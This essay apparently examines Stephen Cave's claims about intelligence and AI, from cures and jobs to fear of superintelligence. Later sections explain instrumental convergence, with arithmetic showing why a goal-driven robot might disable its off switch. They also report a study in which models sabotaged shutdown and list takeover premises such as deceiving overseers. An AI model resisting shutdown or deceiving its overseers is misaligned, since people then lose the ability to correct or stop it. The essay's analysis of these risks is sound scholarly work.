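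The hope of ending disease and poverty depends on the remaining interpretation, that intelligence is the scarcest input, and Cave doesn't examine this separately. It is hard to judge because the scarcest input can change several times while people are solving one problem, as the history of smallpox shows. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. For most of those 181 years doctors knew how to prevent the disease, but they lacked money, organisation and governments willing to cooperate. Intelligence still helped, because in the 1950s researchers found a way to mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat.

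### Where extra intelligence would help

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to work out where intelligence is the scarce input. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

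Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even these geniuses, he argues, would have to wait for cells to grow. Particle physicists already have more theories than data to test them with, and greater intelligence wouldn't supply the data. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits would also slow the geniuses down, and physics would still limit what they could do.

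Time spent waiting limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, of which scientists spend four thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would reduce the four years to about two weeks. The project would still take just over six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast, and an infinitely fast thinker would hardly improve on that.

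Dario Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He argues that AI systems could run many projects at once, so the number of discoveries per year could rise tenfold even if each one still took six years. They might also choose their experiments better and need fewer of them. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments can't start until others finish.

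Amodei's argument that biology has high returns to intelligence is less secure. He notes that a small number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also says that scientists could have made many discoveries much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This may show that they weren't clever enough, but they may instead have had too little money or interest to look. His example of mRNA vaccines also suggests that intelligence wasn't what was lacking, since he says a lack of support from other scientists delayed them. Someone had already had the idea, and a machine with good ideas could also have trouble getting people to back them.

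Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend so much on human constraints such as corruption. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, since it could help dictators as well as their opponents. So he agrees with Cave that intelligence isn't enough, although he is often cited as a great optimist about AI. His claim also passes the restatement test, because he says what the AI he describes could do and which problems those abilities would help with.

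### Mathematics, medicine and productivity in 2026

Mathematics has given the hope its strongest support. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November an AI-assisted proof established the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Generations of very clever people had failed to reach these results, which rule out the view that greater machine intelligence would add little to human knowledge. Mathematicians need almost nothing except intelligence. They don't have to wait for cells to grow or for regulators' approval, and a computer can check a finished proof. Amodei's approach would predict the most dramatic progress in such fields.

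Progress in medicine has been slower. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2021 he founded Isomorphic Labs to develop drugs with such tools. 澎湃新闻 reports that the company had raised about $2.7 billion by October 2026 but was still preparing its first application for a human trial. Five years is not slow for a new drug company, but it is much longer than the day it took to translate OpenAI's proof into a form that a computer could check.

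The effect on the whole economy is harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, which is close to the average since the Second World War. So far, then, the economy has not improved as quickly as the models have. But productivity might have grown more slowly without AI, and companies had only just begun to use the best models. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity took about forty years to raise American factory productivity much, because owners first had to reorganise their factories around electric motors.

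### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify success, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. If they are right about this, the successes in mathematics are a poor guide to what AI will do in politics or medicine.

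Kapoor and his colleagues give Amodei's compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome obstacles by itself. This is somewhat unfair to his essay, which discusses obstacles such as clinical trials at length. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. Amodei expects intelligence to get around such obstacles increasingly over time, whereas Kapoor and his colleagues think people will have to reform their institutions deliberately. They also criticise people who call clinical trials the bottleneck without asking how to make them faster.

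Delays can protect people without holding back progress, as when hospitals wait for independent tests of a new program. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives a good example. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. It also relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of what it "predicted" was what doctors already suspected.

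Another of Cave's worries about Hassabis's plan draws on a tradition of critics, going back to Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer in the 1940s, who blame the desire to master nature for the environmental crisis. On this view, hoping that AI will solve climate change may weaken people's motivation to consume less. That could happen, but Cave gives no evidence that people who hope for technical solutions do less about the climate. Better technology has also helped a great deal by making solar panels about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Eradicating smallpox was an attempt to master nature too, and almost nobody regrets it. The objection is a reason to examine how a particular technology affects the environment, but not to distrust technical solutions in general.

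### Whether intelligence helps a species survive

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions the evolutionary value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. Mass extinctions have not favoured clever species. After only 300,000 years, humans can already destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that nobody has established that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, and that even an AI with the right goals might inherit its dangers.

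Klotz's comparison is not quite fair, because it sets one species against whole groups of species. The horseshoe crabs alive today are not the same species as those of 450 million years ago. He has also picked groups that survived. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they died out. Nobody can calculate whether intelligence makes extinction more likely, because there is only one highly intelligent species to study and it is still alive. Intelligence also offers protection that no crab has. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, a technique that might prevent an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

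Klotz anticipates the objection that survival isn't the only thing worth having, since few people would give up medicine and music so that their descendants could last as long as cyanobacteria. He distinguishes survival value from usefulness and from moral worth, and he accepts that intelligence is extraordinarily useful. His argument therefore doesn't count against the hope that AI will cure diseases. But the same ability produced both vaccines and nuclear weapons, so a list of its achievements leaves out its dangers, and extinction would end everything else that people value.

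### Brilliance and who enters a field

Cave's claim that reverence for brilliance keeps people out of the technology industry relies mainly on a 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, who surveyed academics in 30 disciplines. Disciplines with a stronger belief in innate brilliance awarded fewer doctorates to women and African Americans, but not to Asian Americans, whom American stereotypes portray as gifted. This difference supports the researchers' explanation that stereotypes are responsible for the lower numbers.

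The economists Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, argued that mathematics explained the result for women. They matched 28 of the disciplines to scores on the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. The share of women in a discipline correlated more strongly with its average mathematics score (−0.79) than with its belief in brilliance (−0.58). In a statistical model that included the mathematics score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two, the estimated effect of belief in brilliance fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

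Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions*, replied that this model was unsound because its variables overlapped far too much. They were right. The average scores all lie between 148 and 162, and within such a narrow range the ratio is almost exactly

1 + (mathematics score − verbal score) / 155

For the mathematics scores of 162 and 154, the true ratio and this formula both give 1.052. The ratio therefore adds almost no information to the two scores, and a model that includes all three cannot separate their effects. As a result, Ginther and Kahn's model links higher mathematics scores to more women when the other variables are held constant, the opposite of the simple correlation.

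Ginther and Kahn also ran a fairer test, which left the ratio out and gave more weight to disciplines with more survey responses. They estimated that if one discipline's belief in brilliance was a standard deviation stronger than another's, its share of women was 0.32 standard deviations lower. If beliefs had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that large about 13% of the time. With only 28 disciplines, this result can neither confirm the effect nor rule it out. Cimpian and Leslie report that beliefs still predicted the gender gap in several analyses that avoided the overlap.

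Later studies used other kinds of evidence. *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* (Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie, 2015) found the same pattern in the beliefs of people outside universities. In 2016 Daniel Storage and colleagues, including Cimpian and Leslie, counted how often students used the words "brilliant" and "genius" in 14 million online reviews of their teachers. Fields where students used these words more had fewer women and fewer African Americans. Such correlations cannot show that the emphasis on brilliance keeps anyone out, but experiments can test this more directly. In 2018 Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian asked adults to recommend someone they knew for a job. The adults were less likely to name a woman when the job description stressed intellectual ability.

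Most of this research comes from one group of collaborators, but other researchers have found related patterns. In 2022 Clotilde Napp and Thomas Breda analysed a survey of about half a million fifteen-year-olds in 72 countries. In all but one country, girls were more likely than boys with similar test scores to blame failure on a lack of talent. In a 2010 experiment that Cave cites, managers favoured men over equally good women more strongly when a company described itself as meritocratic.

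Cave's claim is therefore plausible for women, although nobody knows how much of the gap in computer science it explains. Ginther and Kahn think stereotypes matter, but they mainly blame what parents and teachers tell young children. The evidence for African Americans is thinner and mostly correlational. Cave also suggests that AI leaders' talk about intelligence makes the problem worse, but nobody has tested this. A company could test it cheaply by advertising the same job with and without words like "brilliant" and comparing who applies.

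### Whether professionals have most to fear

Cave says fears that lawyers and journalists will lose their jobs to AI may be partly justified, but he expects people who are already marginalised to suffer more. The data on jobs from 2025 and 2026 only partly support him. In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tended to be better educated and better paid than other workers, and were more often women, but they found no clear rise in unemployment among these workers. A 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had hardly changed anyone's pay or hours.

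Young workers seem to have suffered first. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records from millions of American workers. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. But junior programmers who cannot find a first job belong neither to the established elite nor to the marginalised people Cave has in mind.

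Losing a job also harms some people much more than others. In January 2026 Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated how easily American workers could recover from losing their jobs, based on their savings, age, skills and local job market. Most workers who were highly exposed to AI were relatively well placed to adapt, but about 6.1 million were badly placed. About 86% of these were women, many of them secretaries and clerks. This is the best support for Cave's claim about jobs, because a newspaper that reports only on lawyers would miss the office workers who have most to lose.

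Cave's case is stronger for harms other than unemployment. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse about 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. When the state reviewed some 22,000 of the automated decisions, it found that 93% were wrong. The people accused had already lost their jobs, and some went bankrupt. A lawyer replaced by AI at least knows what happened and can look for other work. But the Michigan system was not intelligent in any interesting sense, and officials could have done the same damage with a simple set of rules. Protecting people from such systems requires the right to an explanation and an appeal, whereas helping young programmers and clerks requires training or income support, so a government that addresses one problem still has to address the other.

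## Whether fear of superintelligence projects past domination onto machines

Cave also uses the history of intelligence to explain why people fear that superintelligent machines will enslave them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Western culture has long taught that more intelligent people are entitled to rule less intelligent ones.
2. Educated White men have justified their own power in this way.
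3. People who believe this will expect a machine more intelligent than themselves to rule them.
4. Their fear of superintelligence comes mainly from this expectation, and not from anything they know about machines.

If all four premises are true, the fear is a projection of past domination and poor evidence of what machines will do. Cave's own claim is weaker than the fourth premise. He writes that the history makes the fear "easier to understand", and Parrish and McNeil report him as saying that it explains doomsday views only "in part". In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book about the singularity, Cave also admits that people who project ancient fantasies onto a future technology may still be right about it. He notes that people dreamed of flying for thousands of years and can now fly.

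The third premise is the weakest. Believing that clever people ought to rule is different from expecting that they will. Someone who believed that intelligence gives a right to rule should welcome a superintelligent ruler, and the people who come closest to this view, such as Richard Sutton, do argue that humanity should accept being succeeded by AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears superintelligence more than almost anyone, doesn't think it would be entitled to anything.

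Cave could answer that the elite never sincerely believed that intelligence gives a right to rule, and liked the idea only while it favoured them. He thinks a powerful AI would force them either to hand their privileges to the machine or to give up the belief that justified those privileges. Lincoln had used the same reasoning against slaveholders. It is a good argument against anyone who still holds the belief, but a person can give it up and remain just as afraid. Jefferson denied that Newton's understanding gave him any right over other people, and someone who agrees can still worry that a machine will take power without a right to it.

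### Wells's Martians and Čapek's robots

Cave finds the link between intelligence and domination in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), with Martians in place of machines. At the start of the novel, the narrator asks readers to remember how European settlers exterminated the Tasmanians before judging the invaders too harshly. (Wells thought none had survived, but their descendants live in Tasmania today.) The narrator then asks whether Europeans are merciful enough to complain if the Martians fight in the same spirit.

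In *The War of the Worlds*, Wells deliberately compared the Martian invasion to colonial conquest so that his readers would imagine being on the losing side. His Martians never argue that they deserve to rule. They invade because they want a warmer planet, and their heat rays let them overpower the humans. The novel illustrates what one might call the power claim, that those with greater mental ability can prevail over others, whether or not they are entitled to. It also illustrates a limit to that claim, since bacteria eventually kill the Martians.

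Wells's politics fit Cave's theory better than his plot does. Malik (2024), in *fear of democracy as fear of technology*, describes another Wells novel, in which rulers respond to a new weapon by imposing a benign world dictatorship. Wells thought the common man was "a violent fool in social and public affairs" and wanted a scientifically educated elite to save democracy from itself. Malik sees a similar mixture of awe and fear in the politicians and technology executives who now talk about superintelligence. Wells believed in rule by the educated and imagined invaders with superior minds, but one novelist is weak evidence about a whole culture.

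Čapek's play *R.U.R.* contains a closer match. The robot Radius, whose makers gave him a better brain than the others, refuses to take orders and says he wants to be a master. But the robots also rebel as exploited workers. They kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Slaveholders in the Americas dreaded revolts, especially after the one in Haiti, even though they thought the people they enslaved were less intelligent. Audiences may similarly fear robots because they know how people treat servants and can imagine the servants' revenge. That fear would also project past domination onto machines, but it wouldn't depend on ranking minds by intelligence.

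### Pinker and the "alpha male"

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different charge of projection. He writes that people who predict an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. He argues that despots want power because of how natural selection shaped the human brain, and that nobody has to build a machine with the same desires. He finds it telling that few people who predict a takeover imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

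Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point with the example of horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of work with the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) argues that the important question about a powerful computer is whether it evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

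These are good replies to anyone who thinks a clever machine will want to rule because it is clever, but the philosophers who worry most about superintelligence already agree with Pinker on this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also warns against projecting human motives onto machines, and borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers on which giant insects carried off women in torn dresses. The artists had never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom's own examples of final goals are unrelated to dominance, and include counting the grains of sand on an island.

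Language models also complicate the claim that machines lack our evolved drives. Natural selection did not produce these models, but they learn by predicting text that people wrote, including histories of conquest and stories about robots that refuse to be switched off. A model can learn to imitate domineering people without having evolved a drive to dominate. By training models on such text, people may have literally projected their own behaviour onto machines, and it would be reasonable to fear that behaviour.

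Pinker expected engineers to have plenty of time to add safeguards because AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since been very fast, so that part of his reassurance no longer holds.

### Fear as a business strategy

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, explains the fear politically rather than psychologically. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls talk of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives such as Sam Altman warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology, which attracts investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial.

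O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days while most of the directors who had opposed him left. He concludes that the company's mission was never about saving humanity. The episode shows that commercial interests defeated a board whose job was to restrain the company, but the directors may still have been right to be concerned.

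O'Sullivan's own history of the idea suggests that companies did not invent it. He traces it to the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to a small subculture of futurists. These people had no AI company to promote, and Bostrom's paper came out three years before OpenAI was founded. The profit motive could explain why executives repeat the arguments, but it doesn't show whether the arguments are sound.

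Frightening the public about one's own product would also be an unusual strategy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, and that frightening the public tends to invite regulation. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI existential risk.) AI may be an exception, since a warning that a product could overthrow humanity also advertises its power. O'Sullivan adds that forecasters have repeatedly pushed back the arrival of human-level AI by another couple of decades. That observation looked dated within a year, because some philosophers and executives now say AGI has arrived.

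### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The main argument for fearing superintelligence includes no claim about anyone's right to rule. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It would win no more games if somebody unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to acquire computing power and money, which would improve its chess, and to stop anyone from changing its goal.

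Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 500 wins. If disabling the off switch takes as long as winning 10 games, it can expect 990 wins by doing that first. The robot needs no pride or fear of death to prefer the larger number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by 80,000 Hours, makes the same point about a household robot: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

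Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. His list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if checking had no downside for it.

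He adds qualifications that his critics and followers often leave out. An agent with rivals of similar power may find that grabbing resources isn't worth it, and he says nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect the argument. The argument is most convincing for a single system with no serious opponents.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the idea mathematically. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices it would tend to favour. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires and to keep more options open later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. Real developers don't choose goals at random, however, so the risk could be lower or higher than in his model.

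Russell himself thinks that a different design could avoid the problem. His machine would try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Suppose it is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 20. If it goes ahead whatever the owner does, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If it lets the owner switch it off when the plan is a bad one, the expected value is

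0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

This machine has a reason not to disable its off switch, as long as its owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. Whether a machine resists shutdown therefore depends on its goals as well as its abilities.

### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Omohundro's argument already passes most of the restatement test, because he describes what the robot wants and does without calling it intelligent. A version that ends in people losing control needs more premises:

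1. Somebody builds a system that pursues a goal and plans ahead.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help it to reach that goal.
3. Nothing in its goal or training gives it a strong enough reason to hold back.
4. It is better than people at the tasks that would let it gain control, such as breaking into computers and deceiving its overseers.
5. People don't stop it in time.

The first three premises do not involve any ranking of minds. They would apply equally to a company that pursued only profit. Engineers can also investigate them by watching what systems do. In 2025, for example, the research group Palisade gave AI models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 runs when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in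 9 runs without that instruction and in none with it.

This evidence is about conduct, so a sceptic can accept it without believing in a scale of intelligence. It is limited, because the situation was artificial and the models may have been acting only to finish the problems. Still, two models of roughly similar ability behaved very differently, which suggests that training has a large effect on conduct.

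The fourth premise can reintroduce the old idea of one general ability. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion and obtain resources without human help, because by definition it greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain. But a system could be better than people at something and still fail at it. Markets may be too unpredictable for anyone or anything to beat reliably, and there may be a limit to how far words can persuade someone who has decided not to listen. Anyone making this argument should show how much of each ability a system would need and what the system could do with it.

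On the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast, Russell says that giving the wrong goal to a machine more intelligent than us is like starting a chess match that we wouldn't win. But chess players begin with equal pieces. A strong player who started with an extra queen and rook would beat a program that plays far better than any human. People currently control the power stations, the chip factories and the buildings that house the computers. Some critics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss conclude that people would have many chances to intervene before a machine could manage without them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a machine could manipulate people into giving up these advantages. It might not need to, since companies are already connecting AI systems to their computers and bank accounts to save money.

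Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, suggests that the danger lies in how unequally abilities are distributed rather than in how much intelligence there is. This claim also holds when restated in terms of a specific ability. One company with a system that can break into any bank threatens everyone else, but much less so if the banks have equally good systems for finding their own flaws.

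### What colonial conquest shows

People on both sides of this debate use conquest as evidence. Critics think memories of empire distort the fear of AI, while those who are afraid point to what happened when stronger groups met weaker ones. Russell's version of the latter argument, summarised in an article on Human Progress, is the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide.

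The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a poor example of superior minds defeating inferior ones. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By the time he besieged the Aztec capital two years later, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies were fighting beside him, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Steel and horses also helped. None of these advantages required the Spanish to be more intelligent than the Mexicans, and there is no good reason to think they were.

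Conquest therefore doesn't support the power claim in its simple form. It also doesn't support the view that a machine would need a superior mind to be dangerous. A small force took over a large state by exploiting its divisions and using a few advantages that its opponents couldn't match in time. An AI system that was good at forming alliances and attacking computers might do something similar, even if it was bad at many other things.

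The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them survived. Nobody knows how many attempts by a machine would succeed like Cortés's expedition or fail like Narváez's, though a machine might need to succeed only once.

The comparison with gorillas has a similar weakness. People with brains like ours lived for most of the past 300,000 years without threatening gorillas much. They became dangerous after they had accumulated tools, farms and large societies, so a better brain was not enough. But a new AI system doesn't need thousands of years to catch up, because it starts with most of what people have written down.

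The motives of conquerors are harder to attribute to machines. Cortés's men wanted gold and status. A machine would need some other reason to take what belongs to people, and the argument from instrumental goals is meant to supply one. Past conquests show what can happen to people who lose a contest for power, but they don't show whether a machine would start one.

### Who is afraid of superintelligence

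In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 New York Times article, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". She suggested that for them the biggest threat might be an artificial "apex predator", whereas people who already face discrimination have more immediate threats. Cave takes up her remark and adds that this group has the most to lose from a more intelligent rival, and that people outside it may worry less because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

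Crawford was probably right that the loudest voices in 2016, who included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom, were affluent White men. But some prominent sceptics have been too, among them Pinker and, by 2024, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then a senior executive at Meta. If the same kind of person dominates both sides, belonging to that group can't explain why someone is afraid, though it does more to explain whom newspapers quote.

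If Cave is right, privileged men should be the most worried, but in surveys they seem to be the most hopeful. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, they found more support for developing AI among people who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 63% of male AI experts and 36% of female ones expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. However, these questions were about AI in general, and someone can expect AI to be harmful because of jobs or surveillance without thinking about superintelligence.

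The evidence about race is weaker, since Zhang and Dafoe did not list race among the main differences they found. Differences between countries give Cave's theory a little support. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. A Western belief in rule by the intelligent might contribute to this gap, but so might recent economic growth or trust in government.

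Public appeals have also attracted a wider range of people than Crawford described. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, the musician will.i.am and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Organisers pick prominent people partly to show variety, so the list doesn't show who is typically afraid, but it does show that the fear is not confined to one group.

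*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, fits Crawford's description better. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Many of them are presumably well-paid men, but they also work with the most advanced systems, so their concern could come from what they know as easily as from their social position.

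### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Crawford's larger complaint was that worrying about superintelligence is "a distraction" from discrimination by existing software. An editorial in *Nature* made the same charge in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its advice to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The fear could be a distraction even if it is well founded, because people can neglect one real danger while they attend to another.

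Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were more worried about these harms than about catastrophe throughout.

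In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers indifferent to bias or fraud, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do.

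*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it also doesn't cover governments and funders. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearing days, and a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. O'Sullivan argues that the distraction happens among these institutions. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its most forceful requirements on the largest models, that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks, and that wealthy supporters of effective altruism have drawn young researchers towards superintelligence.

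Swoboda and colleagues think there is little evidence that talk of extinction distracts even institutions from present harms. They point out that Biden's order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that funding for AI ethics groups continued. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a system under control. Their examples show that politicians still addressed present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

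Experts don't seem to have lost sight of present harms either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was only about twice as common as chance, and no single concern crowded out the others.

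People in poorer countries have a more specific complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries put those risks first. It points out that misinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before language models existed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't answer this objection, because they surveyed only Americans and Britons.

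Some present harms have little to do with the argument about superintelligence, as O'Sullivan's example of content moderators shows. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse and violence so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Many suffer lasting psychological harm, and they earn a fraction of what Silicon Valley engineers do. Their employers could pay them properly and provide counselling whether or not a machine ever tries to take over.
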